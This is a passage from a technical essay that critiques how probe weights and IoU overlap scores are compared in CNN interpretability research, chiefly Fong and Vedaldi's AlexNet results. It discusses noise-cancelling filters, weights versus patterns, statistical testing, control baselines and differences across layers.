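It is still positive exactly when p is greater than b. But the firing area has dropped out, so a filter that covers a tiny part of the concept can get as large a weight as one that covers much more. Filter E in the table is such a case. (Without the logarithms, the weight never settles and keeps growing in the direction of the first step.)

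| Filter | Fires on | Overlap with the dog | Precision | IoU | First step | Settled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 pixels | 40 | 80% | 0.040 | 35 | 3.58 |
| B | 50 pixels | 20 | 40% | 0.019 | 15 | 1.79 |
| C | 50 pixels | 4 | 8% | 0.004 | −1 | −0.25 |
| D | 400 pixels | 45 | 11% | 0.033 | 5 | 0.13 |
| E | 5 pixels | 4 | 80% | 0.004 | 3.5 | 3.58 |

A and E end up with the same weight, although A's IoU is ten times E's. So longer training can weaken the correlation even when the filters don't interact.

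Filters that fire in the same places do affect each other's weights. Suppose the layer contains an exact copy of A. The first step gives the copy the same 35 as A, because at zero weights each filter's step doesn't depend on the others. The probe's prediction depends only on the sum of the two weights, which eventually settles at 3.58. If both start at zero, each gets 1.79, the same as B, although A and its copy each have twice B's IoU. With a second copy of A, each of the three would get 1.19, less than B. The more filters a layer has for a concept, the less weight each one gets, while their overlap scores stay the same.

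Identical filters also make weights harder to reproduce. Only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, so weights of 3 and 0.58 predict as well as 1.79 and 1.79, and the starting values decide which pair training reaches. Real filters are rarely exact copies, but near-copies cause the same problem to a lesser degree. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* reports that several runs for the same concept give different weight vectors, and calls this a major disadvantage of linear probes. It addresses this by training several probes, scaling their weight vectors to the same length and combining them. Fong and Vedaldi describe no such averaging, so some of the scatter in their plots may come from the particular training run.

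### Filters that cancel noise

A filter can also get a large weight without carrying any information about the concept. The simplest example has two filters with responses

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

where s is the signal a researcher wants to recover and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second response from the first gives s exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second filter gets as large a weight as the first, though it reveals nothing about s on its own.

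The same thing can happen with Net2Vec's maps of ones and zeros. Suppose filter F fires on 100 pixels. It fires alone on 50 of them, and 40 of those lie on the dog. Filter G also fires on the other 50, which might be patches of brown carpet and similar texture, and only 5 of those lie on the dog. G fires nowhere else.

G fires on the dog as often as chance predicts, so its first step is 5 − 5 = 0, while F's is 45 − 10 = 35. But the probe can do better by learning that F is unreliable where G fires. With a cross-entropy loss, F's weight settles at 3.58. The dog is no more likely where both fire than elsewhere, so the best sum of their weights is zero, and G's weight settles at −3.58. The two weights are the same size, even though F's IoU is 0.043 and G's is 0.005.

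Fong and Vedaldi set negative weights to zero before they computed the correlation, which hides cases like G. On their scatter plots, G would have a weight of zero and a score close to zero, so it would look like more evidence for the correlation. Their weight share doesn't depend on the sign of a weight, so F and G would count as contributing equally to "dog".

Setting negative weights to zero does not hide every filter that cancels noise. If the first response were s − n instead of s + n, the best weights would be 1 and 1, and the second filter would appear on the plot with a large positive weight and a low score.

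### Weights and patterns

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain imaging in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field train linear models to read a mental state from many sensors. Haufe and colleagues pointed out that a sensor can get a large weight purely because it helps cancel noise in the others, although researchers had often taken a large weight to mean that the sensor picks up the relevant brain activity.

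They distinguished a model's weights, which combine the inputs to recover a signal, from its pattern, which is how strongly the signal shows up in each input. In the example with s and n, the weights are (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because a change in s changes only the first response.

For a model fitted by least squares, the relation between the two is

w = Σ⁻¹ c

where c lists each input's covariance with the target, which is the pattern up to a constant factor, and Σ is the matrix of covariances among the inputs. If s and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, then c is (1, 0), Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the formula gives w = (1, −1). If the inputs were uncorrelated and equally variable, Σ would have no effect except on scale, and the weights would be proportional to the pattern. Researchers do fit concept vectors this way. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a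 review, describes regression concept vectors, which use least squares for concepts that vary by degree.

The distinction also helps explain the first training step. The quantity i_k − b·a_k is the covariance between the filter's map and the concept's label, multiplied by the number of pixels. It is also proportional to how much more often the filter fires on the concept than off it. Filter A fires on 4% of the dog's pixels and 0.11% of the rest, and multiplying the difference, 0.0389, by 10,000 · b · (1 − b) = 900 gives 35. After its first step, a Net2Vec probe that starts from zero therefore has weights proportional to the pattern. Further training gradually adjusts them for the relations between filters.

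IoU is much closer to a pattern than to a weight, because it scores each filter on its own. When weight and IoU agree, the filters may overlap too little for the adjustment to matter, or training may have stopped before the adjustment had gone far. The published correlations cannot separate these explanations, so they don't show whether the agreement comes from AlexNet itself or from the probe's training schedule.

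Papers on concept vectors do not always distinguish weights from patterns. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) describes a probe's weight vector as, intuitively, the direction in a layer's output that "adds the concept", but that describes a pattern. In the example with s and n, adding the weight vector (1, −1) to the responses raises the concept signal s by 2 but also lowers n by 1, whereas adding the pattern (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Schwalbe and colleagues describe the weights more exactly, as the normal vector of a plane that separates concept positions from other positions. A plane that separates two groups well need not be at right angles to the line between their averages.

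In *Navigating Neural Space*, from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, Pahde and colleagues applied Haufe and colleagues' argument to concept vectors in image networks. They argued that unrelated signals influence the weights of a classifier trained to separate images with and without a concept, so the direction it gives can differ from the concept's own. They proposed computing concept vectors from patterns instead.

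Switching from weights to patterns would not help much in testing whether weight goes with interpretability. A pattern measures excess overlap, so it would correlate highly with IoU almost by definition. A concept weight is worth comparing with the overlap score because it is adjusted for the other filters, which makes it a separate quantity.

### The same comparison in language models

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared rankings of single neurons by IoU and by probe weight. It used three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. A neuron in these models is one of the numbers that a layer computes for each word. The concepts in the main results are parts of speech, such as kinds of noun and verb.

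For the IoU ranking, the researchers marked the words on which a neuron's activation exceeded a threshold, and measured the overlap with the words that had the right part of speech. For the weight rankings, they trained linear classifiers and sorted neurons by the absolute size of their weights. They did this with three penalties on large weights:

- Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero and keeps a few strong neurons.
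- Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, which tends to spread weight over groups of correlated neurons.
- LCA combines the two penalties.

Another ranking, Probeless, sorts neurons by the difference between their average activation on words with the concept and on words without it. That difference is a pattern in Haufe and colleagues' sense, although Fan and colleagues do not describe it that way.

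They then took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from each ranking and measured how much the lists had in common, as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appeared in either list. These are the averages for BERT, with each method compared against the others:

| Ranking | Average overlap with the other rankings |
|---|---|
| Probeless (difference in averages) | 0.269 |
| LCA weights | 0.258 |
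| Lasso weights | 0.240 |
| Ridge weights | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.156 |
| Random order | 0.021 |

Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.156 share about 27% of their neurons. IoU therefore agrees with the other methods far more than chance would predict, but most neurons on its list are missing from a typical other list. The averages include a further method that agreed poorly with all the others, which lowers them all somewhat. Ridge, the penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, never had more than 29% in common with any other method, including IoU.

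Patterns agreed much better with weights than with IoU. In one comparison on BERT, Probeless overlapped 66% with LCA and 55% with Lasso, but never more than 30% with IoU. The weak link in these models is therefore mostly the one between pattern and IoU.

Fan and colleagues suggest that IoU may pick neurons that often exceed the threshold regardless of the word. Another likely reason that weight and IoU disagree is that IoU only counts high activations. A neuron in a language model can mark nouns by going strongly negative, which gives it a large absolute weight and a low IoU. Net2Vec avoids this source of disagreement because its locating probes receive only the maps of ones and zeros that are also used to compute the overlap score. A probe trained on the full range of AlexNet's responses might show a weaker correlation.

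The results by layer fit the account of redundant filters. Fan and colleagues also measured how well each method's ranking agreed with a combined ranking from all the methods. From layer 6 to layer 12 of BERT, this agreement fell from 0.545 to 0.395 for Lasso and from 0.544 to 0.391 for LCA, but only from 0.550 to 0.515 for Probeless. They attribute the difficulty of the last layer to its highly correlated neurons. When several neurons carry similar information, a classifier can divide the weight among them in many nearly equivalent ways, but each neuron's difference in averages stays the same.

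In RoBERTa's last layer, Ridge reached 0.510 and Lasso reached 0.350, so the choice of penalty can matter as much as the neurons. Fong and Vedaldi mention no penalty, so their weights depend on the loss, the starting values and how long training ran.

### Whether the network uses the filter

A concept weight belongs to the probe, and the network never uses it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) stress that they train their probes "entirely independently of the model itself". This independence lets them measure how suitable each layer's output is for classification without changing the network. It also means that a large weight shows only that a filter's output is useful to the probe.

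Filter A and its copy, for example, get equal weights from the probe and have equal IoUs. But AlexNet's next layer has separate parameters for each filter, and training could have left the copy's parameters near zero. The network's output would then depend on A but hardly on the copy, and neither the concept weight nor the IoU would show this difference.

Schwalbe and colleagues extend the argument to an extreme case. A picture already contains enough information to find the dog, since people can do it by looking. So a network that passed its input along unchanged would, in principle, also count as having "knowledge" of dogs. The argument has less force for Net2Vec than for more powerful probes. *Concept Embedding Analysis* describes Net2Vec's probe as a 1 × 1 convolution, so it applies the same weights at every position and uses only the responses at that position. Such a probe could find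 red pixels in an unprocessed photograph, but not dogs. A successful dog probe on conv5 therefore shows that AlexNet has made dogs easier to find, but not that AlexNet's later layers use the filters with the largest weights to recognise them.

Fan and colleagues show that a probe can succeed without revealing much about particular neurons. They trained a classifier on selected BERT neurons to tell words with a given part of speech from an equal number of other words, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 98% of the time with the 100 neurons that Ridge ranked highest, and 92% of the time with 100 neurons chosen at random. It may be learning the task from whatever inputs it gets, or the information may be spread across much of the layer. In both cases, many different sets of neurons would work, and BERT doesn't necessarily depend on the ones that a probe ranks highest.

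TCAV, a method that Kim and colleagues developed at about the same time as Net2Vec, connects a concept vector to the network's behaviour by measuring how a class score changes when the activations move slightly in the vector's direction. But if the direction comes from a classifier's weights, noise can make the result misleading. Suppose a network's output equals x₂ in the example with s and n, so that it depends on the noise alone. Moving along the weight vector (1, −1) lowers the output, which would wrongly suggest that the concept lowers the class score. Moving along the pattern (1, 0) leaves the output unchanged, which correctly suggests that the concept has no effect. Pahde and colleagues tested their pattern-based vectors on this kind of task.

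Even with the right direction, such a test applies to a whole concept vector, which usually involves many filters. To find out whether the network depends on one filter, researchers have to change that filter's output and see whether the network's answers change, as removal experiments do.

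## How should the correlation be tested?

Fong and Vedaldi's test rules out chance as the explanation for most of their correlations. But it compares each correlation with zero, and the way a probe learns its weights already pushes the correlation above zero. A more informative test would compare each correlation with the one the same procedure gives when the filters have learned nothing about the concept.

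### One concept in one layer

For the concept "dog" in conv5, Pearson's correlation coefficient is

r = Σ (x_k − x̄)(y_k − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_k − x̄)² · Σ (y_k − ȳ)² )

where x_k is the clipped weight of filter k (its weight in the dog probe, or zero if that is negative), y_k is its IoU, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the layer. If the 256 points lie on a rising straight line, r is 1. If a straight line is no help in predicting the score from the weight, r is 0.

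The null hypothesis is that the true correlation is zero. "True" is an odd word here, because the 256 filters are the whole layer and not a sample from it. The standard test treats them as independent draws from an endless supply of similar filters. It turns r and the number of filters n into

t = r · √( (n − 2) / (1 − r²) )

and compares t with the values that chance would produce. With 256 filters, an r of 0.17 gives t = 2.75, just past the 2.60 that corresponds to p = 0.01. In a smaller layer, the same r would give a smaller t.

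A p-value below 0.01 means that, if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions were true, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur less than 1% of the time. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, nor does it measure the strength of the relationship. A significant correlation can also be negative, because the usual test counts strong correlations in either direction, and Fong and Vedaldi do not report how many of theirs were positive.

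A confidence interval is more useful. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.29 for an r of 0.17, and 0.63 to 0.76 for an r of 0.7.

### What strains the test

The formula for t assumes normally distributed values and independent filters, and AlexNet's filters fit neither assumption well.

Clipping sets every negative weight to zero, so many of the points in the scatter plot may fall on a single vertical line. The overlap scores are also skewed, with most filters near zero and a few much higher, and those few can largely determine r. Both features of the data make the p-value less reliable, although clipping can't create a relationship by itself, because weights that are unrelated to the scores stay unrelated after clipping.

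A permutation test doesn't need the data to have any particular shape. The researcher shuffles the weights among the filters many times and recomputes r after each shuffle. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with r at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added ones keep p from being zero. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this formula to test how similarly models represent the same inputs.

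Shuffling does not solve the problem of dependent filters. Suppose every filter in conv5 came in four identical copies with equal weights. The layer would contain only 64 different filters, but both tests would treat it as having 256 independent ones. For an r of 0.17, the t-test gives p = 0.006 with 256 filters and p = 0.18 with 64. Real filters are less redundant than that, but nobody has worked out the effective number of independent filters in conv5 for testing this correlation.

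One remedy is to treat groups of similar filters as single items. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does something similar for a network that processes DNA sequences. Its method, CUTTIE, sorts a layer's units into a tree of clusters according to how strongly their activations correlate. It tests the whole layer first, then tests smaller clusters only if the larger cluster containing them passes. For the AlexNet correlations, a researcher could cluster the filters in the same way and resample whole clusters instead of single filters to get a confidence interval for r.

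The overlap scores also contain sampling error, because they come from a limited number of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives a limit on this error for scores that treat each image as a single yes or no. With 95% probability, the measured IoU is within √( ln(40) / 2N ) of the true one, where N is the number of images in which the filter fires, the concept appears, or both. For N = 100 the limit is 0.14, which is larger than most overlap scores. The typical error is smaller than this limit, but for rare concepts it could still hide a real correlation. Yan and colleagues also measured how stable a filter's best-matching concept is by redrawing the images 100 times, with repeats allowed. The same method would show how much r depends on the particular images in Broden.

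Finally, Fong and Vedaldi appear to have chosen the clipping rule by eye. They write that the score "visually" appears to follow the clipped weight, and then test that relationship. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection can reinforce a researcher's expectations and adds to the choices that can bias a result. Any bias here is probably small, since a rule suggested by a few plots is unlikely to fit hundreds of other concepts by chance. Still, a replication should fix the rule in advance, test it on a different network, and also report the results for unclipped weights.

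### Pearson and Spearman

Suppose a layer has only these eight filters, with invented numbers:

| Filter | Clipped weight | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| G | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| H | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Pearson's r is 0.89, with p = 0.003 from a t-test, but r is exactly zero without filter A. Spearman's correlation is 0.33, with a p-value of about 0.4. It replaces each value with its rank before computing r, so A ranks first but the size of its lead has no effect.

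A permutation test on Pearson's r gives p = 0.065, about 20 times the t-test's p-value. A shuffle can reach r = 0.89 only if it assigns the largest weight to A, which happens one time in eight, and arranges the other weights to fit at least as well as they do in the table, which happens about half the time.

In conv5, a shuffle would give the largest weight back to the same filter only 0.4% of the time (1 in 256). If one filter is far ahead of the rest on both measures, a p-value below 0.01 may therefore mean only that this filter comes first on both, which is a narrower finding than "filters with larger weights have higher scores".

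Spearman's correlation has the opposite weakness. It counts the order of two filters with scores of 0.001 and 0.002 as much as the order of two with 0.1 and 0.2. The order of near-zero scores is largely noise, and many clipped weights are tied at zero, so Spearman's correlation could be low even if the top 20 filters ranked the same by weight and by score.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found a similar weakness when correlating a unit's activations with a concept's labels. A good measure of the match should fall when some labels are missing or wrong ones are added. In the final layer of a ResNet-18, Pearson's correlation fell 99% of the time in both checks. Spearman's fell 60% of the time with missing labels and 37% with extra ones.

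Reporting both coefficients, along with Pearson's r recalculated without the top filter, would show whether a correlation depends on one filter or on many.

### 682 tests at once

If the tests are valid, chance alone would produce an average of only about 7 significant concepts per layer, far fewer than the 560 or so in conv5. Dependence between the tests doesn't change this average, but it does affect how much the number varies. The tests are clearly dependent, since "dog" and "cat" have similar weight vectors and many "leg" pixels are also "dog" pixels. An accident that produces a high r for one concept is likely to do the same for related concepts, so chance would tend to produce no false positives in most layers and many in a few. Even in the most extreme case, 560 or more concepts could pass by chance at most 1.2% of the time, because a higher rate would raise the average above 7. With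 realistic dependence, the probability would be far lower.

A separate problem is deciding which of the 560 to believe. False discovery control limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher accepts. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable share q, such as 5%.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest position i at which the p-value is no more than i · q / m.
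4. Accept that result and all those before it.

In conv5, the p-value at position 560 is below 0.01, and the limit there is 560 × 0.05 / 682 = 0.041, so all of these concepts remain significant after the correction. This is common when most results are strong. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) tested 72 labels, and the correction removed only one of 43 significant results.

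The method's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version that holds under any dependence divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.1 for 682 tests. But no such correction can fix p-values that are already too small, for example because the filters within a layer are redundant.

In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) deal with related concepts more directly. Each time they shuffle the samples, they use the same order for all concept labels, so concepts that usually occur together still do. They use the largest value from each shuffle to set the significance threshold for every test, which controls the chance of even one false positive.

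### Tests of single matches

Recent statistical work has mostly tested whether one unit matches one concept, not whether weight and overlap are correlated across a layer. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) were concerned that the small IoU scores from Network Dissection might be random. Their method, INVERT, instead uses the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, a standard rank test, so each match comes with a p-value. In one example, a poor label for a unit had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels for the same unit had p-values below 0.005.

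INVERT searches many concepts for the one with the highest AUC, and the best of many matches will often look significant by chance. A fair test needs images not used in the search or a correction for the search. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* notes that INVERT makes no correction for multiple tests and treats units as independent. AUC is also noisy for rare concepts. In simulations by Yan and colleagues with a concept present in one image in 1,000, AUC had a much larger error than IoU.

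Later studies handle these problems differently. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applied the Mann–Whitney test to 32 neurons that had already passed another check. It found 29 significant at p < 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) corrected for the number of tests but assumed that scores are independent across neurons. The shuffles in *ConceptTracer* avoid that assumption.

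Knauer and colleagues also compared the neurons they had matched to concepts with those chosen by sparse probes, which use only a few neurons. In TabPFN, a network for tables of data, the probes used only some of the best-matching neurons and left out the most selective ones. So the neurons most useful to a probe need not be the ones that match a concept best.

Tests like INVERT's could show which AlexNet filters have overlap scores that differ from noise. If only 15 of 256 filters have a real match with "dog", the correlation among the other 241 has little meaning.

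### Better comparisons than zero

The probe's training favours a positive r, so rejecting r = 0 is a weak result. In a well-known neuroscience warning about weak comparisons, researchers in 2009 showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers make similar mistakes and should test their findings against networks that cannot have learned what the findings describe.

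The **shuffled-mask control** keeps the trained network but breaks the link between pictures and labels. The researcher gives each Broden image all the masks of another image from the same source collection, keeping training and validation images apart, then retrains the probes and recomputes the overlap scores and r. Moving all of an image's masks together preserves the overlap between concepts such as "leg" and "dog". The correlations should be close to zero, apart from effects such as objects and filter responses both tending towards the middle of the picture. The control is therefore a good check on the significance test. If 5% of the shuffled concepts have p < 0.01, the test gives about five times as many false positives as it should.

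To compare against an untrained network, the researcher gives AlexNet random parameters, recomputes every filter's threshold, and repeats the whole analysis. Any remaining correlation comes from the images, the architecture and the probe. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much this comparison can change a conclusion. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers also contained this information, but much of it was already in the input and survived a pass through random layers. Similarly, an untrained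 AlexNet filter that happens to respond to blue could overlap with "sky" and get a large weight for it.

An untrained network may have a lower r simply because its overlap scores are all close to zero, which makes noise a larger share of their variation. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the scores alongside r.

One test would be to measure r after rotating the filters, which nobody appears to have done. Bau and colleagues used a rotation to replace the 256 filters of conv5, in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, with 256 random mixtures of them. This loses no information because the next layer could undo it. The number of different concepts with a detector still fell by 80%, so the match with human concepts depends on the particular filters and not on the layer's information as a whole. If the mixtures had the same r as the real filters, the correlation would be a general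 property of probes and overlap scores. However, Net2Vec's probes receive only ones and zeros, and thresholding the mixtures keeps different information from thresholding the original filters, which complicates the comparison.

**Control labels.** In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a successful probe reveals something about a network or has just learned the task itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. On the outputs of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents this comparison as a baseline for probes.

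An image version of the control task could invent concepts by grouping real ones at random, so that "concept 1" covers lamps, cows and bridges. The masks would still fit real objects, and a cow filter would probably get a positive weight for concept 1 and overlap somewhat with its masks. If such groups had correlations as high as "dog" does, a high r would not show that the layer represents dogs as a meaningful category. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed random label makes the task unnatural, because a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Random groups of objects would be unnatural in a similar way, so they should at least match the real concepts in size and number of images.

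Fong and Vedaldi tested 256 filters and 682 concepts on one trained AlexNet. Adding filters or concepts cannot show whether another training run would give the same result. To find out, a researcher has to train several networks from different random starting points and reduce each to one number, such as the median r in conv5. If five networks gave 0.42, 0.47, 0.44, 0.50 and 0.42, the mean would be 0.45, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.49 based on five observations. Bau and colleagues found similar numbers of concept detectors in AlexNets trained from different starting points, which makes it plausible that r would also be stable.

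### What to report

A repeat of the AlexNet test could follow this protocol:

1. Before computing any correlations, fix the clipping rule, the layers, and the minimum number of images and minimum size for a concept.
2. For each concept, compute Pearson's r, Spearman's correlation, and Pearson's r without the top filter. Get intervals by resampling images and clusters of similar filters.
3. For each layer, report the whole distribution of r and the share of concepts for which it is positive, as well as the share that passes a significance test.
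4. Run the same analysis on the controls, and subtract the control's r from the real one for each concept.
5. Repeat everything on at least five separately trained networks, and base the final interval on the differences between networks.

With invented numbers, the conv5 result might be reported as follows: "The median r was 0.45, and half of the concepts fell between 0.30 and 0.60. The correlation was positive for 96% of concepts. Untrained networks had a median r of 0.20, and the median excess over them was 0.24, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.29 across ten networks." The published figure for conv5, that the correlation was significant at p < 0.01 for 82% of concepts, is compatible with this result, but also with a median r of 0.25 and no excess over an untrained network.

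## How does the relationship change across layers?

In AlexNet, significant correlations between weight and overlap are much more common in the later layers than in the first. The relationship may get stronger with depth, but the layers also have different numbers of filters, and a correlation of a given size is more likely to be significant in a layer with more filters.

### Layer size

Fong and Vedaldi report the share of concepts with p < 0.01 in each layer. The three columns to the right of that share are new calculations that don't appear in their paper.

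| Layer | Filters | Share of concepts with p < 0.01 | Lowest r that passes | Expected share if r were 0.2 for every concept | Single r that would give the reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 47.33% | 0.32 | 16% | 0.31 |
| conv2 | 192 | 69.12% | 0.19 | 58% | 0.22 |
| conv3 | 384 | 81.14% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.18 |
| conv4 | 256 | 79.13% | 0.16 | 74% | 0.21 |
| conv5 | 256 | 82.47% | 0.16 | 74% | 0.22 |

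The reported figures are shares of concepts, so they don't show how strong the correlations are. In a layer of 256 filters, nearly every concept would pass whether the typical correlation was 0.4 or 0.9. Like the share for conv5, the other four don't correspond to whole numbers of concepts out of 682, so different concepts may be missing from different layers.

The lowest r that passes comes from the standard t-test. To get the expected share, suppose that the underlying correlation is 0.2 for every concept and that the measured values scatter around it by chance. If r_min is the lowest r that passes and n is the number of filters, the share that passes is about

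Φ( ( atanh 0.2 − atanh r_min ) · √(n − 3) )

where atanh is a function that makes the scatter of correlations roughly normal, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For conv1 this gives Φ((0.203 − 0.331) · √61) = Φ(−1.00), or 16%. The calculation treats filters as independent, so it is only a rough guide for layers with many similar filters.

Layer size could explain why the share rises from conv1 to conv3. If the correlation were 0.2 in every layer, the share would rise from 16% to 92%, more steeply than it actually does.

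Layer size can't explain the results after conv3. The number of filters drops from 384 to 256, which should lower the share of concepts that pass by about 18 percentage points, but the share hardly changes. Conv4 and conv5 have the same number of filters, so the small difference between them must have another cause. A uniform correlation of 0.2 also doesn't fit conv1, where three times as many concepts pass as it predicts.

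The last column gives the correlation each layer would need to produce its share if all concepts in that layer had the same correlation. This value is highest in conv1, at 0.31, and lowest in conv3. The share could therefore rise across layers even if the relationship is strongest in the first layer.

But concepts surely differ in their correlations, which changes the answer. Suppose that in every layer half of the concepts have a correlation of 0.5 and the other half have none. About 48% would then pass in conv1 and about 50% in each of the other layers, so layer size would make almost no difference. A rise to 82% would mean that many more concepts have a real correlation in the later layers.

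The median correlation in each layer would largely settle this, but Fong and Vedaldi don't report it. Another option is to draw 64 filters at random from each layer, compute the correlations on those alone, and count how many pass the threshold, which would then be 0.32 for every layer. But a random 64 of conv5's 256 filters would include the best filter for a given concept only a quarter of the time, which matters if a correlation depends mostly on that filter.

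### What the filters detect

The layers also respond to different things. Zhou and colleagues counted the filters of each type in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They included a filter only if raters had accepted a person's written description of it.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Filters with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
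| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts of objects | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures make up 55 of the 57 describable filters in conv1 but only 35 of the 194 in conv5, where objects and parts make up 130. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of every architecture they tested. They attribute this to each layer building on the one before it, which lets later layers represent more complex things.

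Depth alone doesn't produce object detectors. Bau and colleagues found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors in conv5 of AlexNets trained without human labels. A network trained to colour greyscale images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

The types of filter in each layer affect what the correlation test measures, because Fong and Vedaldi used the same concepts for every layer. Their 682 concepts exclude textures and scenes and include at most 11 colours and 32 materials, so at least 639 are objects or parts of objects. In conv1, the test therefore mostly measures whether the weights of filters for colours and simple patterns correlate with how well those filters outline objects such as sofas and trucks.

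Conv1 filters outline concepts badly. The supplement to Fong and Vedaldi lists one that probably responds to red and matches 44 concepts better than any other filter in its layer. It scores 0.22 for "bird feeder" and 0.10 for "red", but only 0.016 for "person" and 0.006 for "sofa". Only six of its 44 scores exceed 0.04, the usual cut-off for a detector. Another conv1 filter is the best match for "binder", "doors", "cage", "radiator" and "ladder", which suggests it responds to parallel edges.

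Single conv1 filters also do poorly at detecting whether an object is present. Fong and Vedaldi tested the best filter for each of 20 everyday concepts on equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best filters scored 48% for "dog", 47% for "horse" and 44% for "train".

This makes it less surprising that fewer concepts pass in conv1. Nearly half (47%) still do, probably partly because objects have typical colours and outlines. Swimming pools are usually blue, for example, so a filter for blue covers part of a pool and also gets a positive weight in the probe. The first step of a probe's training links weight to overlap in any layer, even one without object detectors, so the 47% is weak evidence that conv1 represents objects.

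### Noise in the scores and the weights

Overlap scores generally rise with depth, both for the best single filters and for weighted combinations of filters. Fong and Vedaldi name colours as the notable exception, which is consistent with the counts of filter types: colour filters are common in the early layers and scarce in conv5.

Higher scores can strengthen a correlation without any change in the underlying relationship, because noise then makes up less of their variation. Noise shrinks a correlation to roughly

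r_measured = r_true · √( R_w · R_s )

where R_w and R_s are the fractions of the variation in weights and in scores that are not noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the weights contain no noise. If a quarter of the variation in scores is noise, the measured correlation is about 0.43. If three quarters is noise, it is 0.25, which is high enough to pass in conv5 but not in conv1. A small layer with low scores therefore has two disadvantages in the test, even if its filters follow the same rule as those in other layers.

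The weights seem to become less reliable with depth. From conv1 to conv5, the weighted combination did worse than the best single filter for a growing share of concepts, which is a sign of poorly trained weights. The measured correlation may stay roughly level from conv3 to conv5 because the scores get better while the weights get worse. Fong and Vedaldi don't report the noise in either quantity, so this is only a possibility.

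They partly blame low resolution for the poor weights. A concept that fills 1% of the picture covers about 30 positions of a map in conv1 and about seven in conv2, but fewer than two in the 13 × 13 maps of conv5. Conv3 and conv4 also have 13 × 13 maps, yet the combination failed less often there than in conv5, so resolution can't be the only cause of the decline. It also can't explain any difference between conv3 and conv5 in the correlation.

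Resolution affects the overlap scores in GoogLeNet, a deeper network. Two of its layers with 14 × 14 maps located concepts better than later layers with 7 × 7 maps. Fong and Vedaldi also found that these layers did better than the last convolutional layers of VGG16, whose maps are the same size. Overlap can therefore drop towards the end of a network because the maps are coarser, even if the filters' meanings are just as clear.

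### Interpretability in 835 networks

The machine interpretability score (MIS) avoids much of the resolution problem because it averages each activation map into one number. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 vision networks. They compared layers by relative depth, from 0 for the first layer analysed to 1 for the last.

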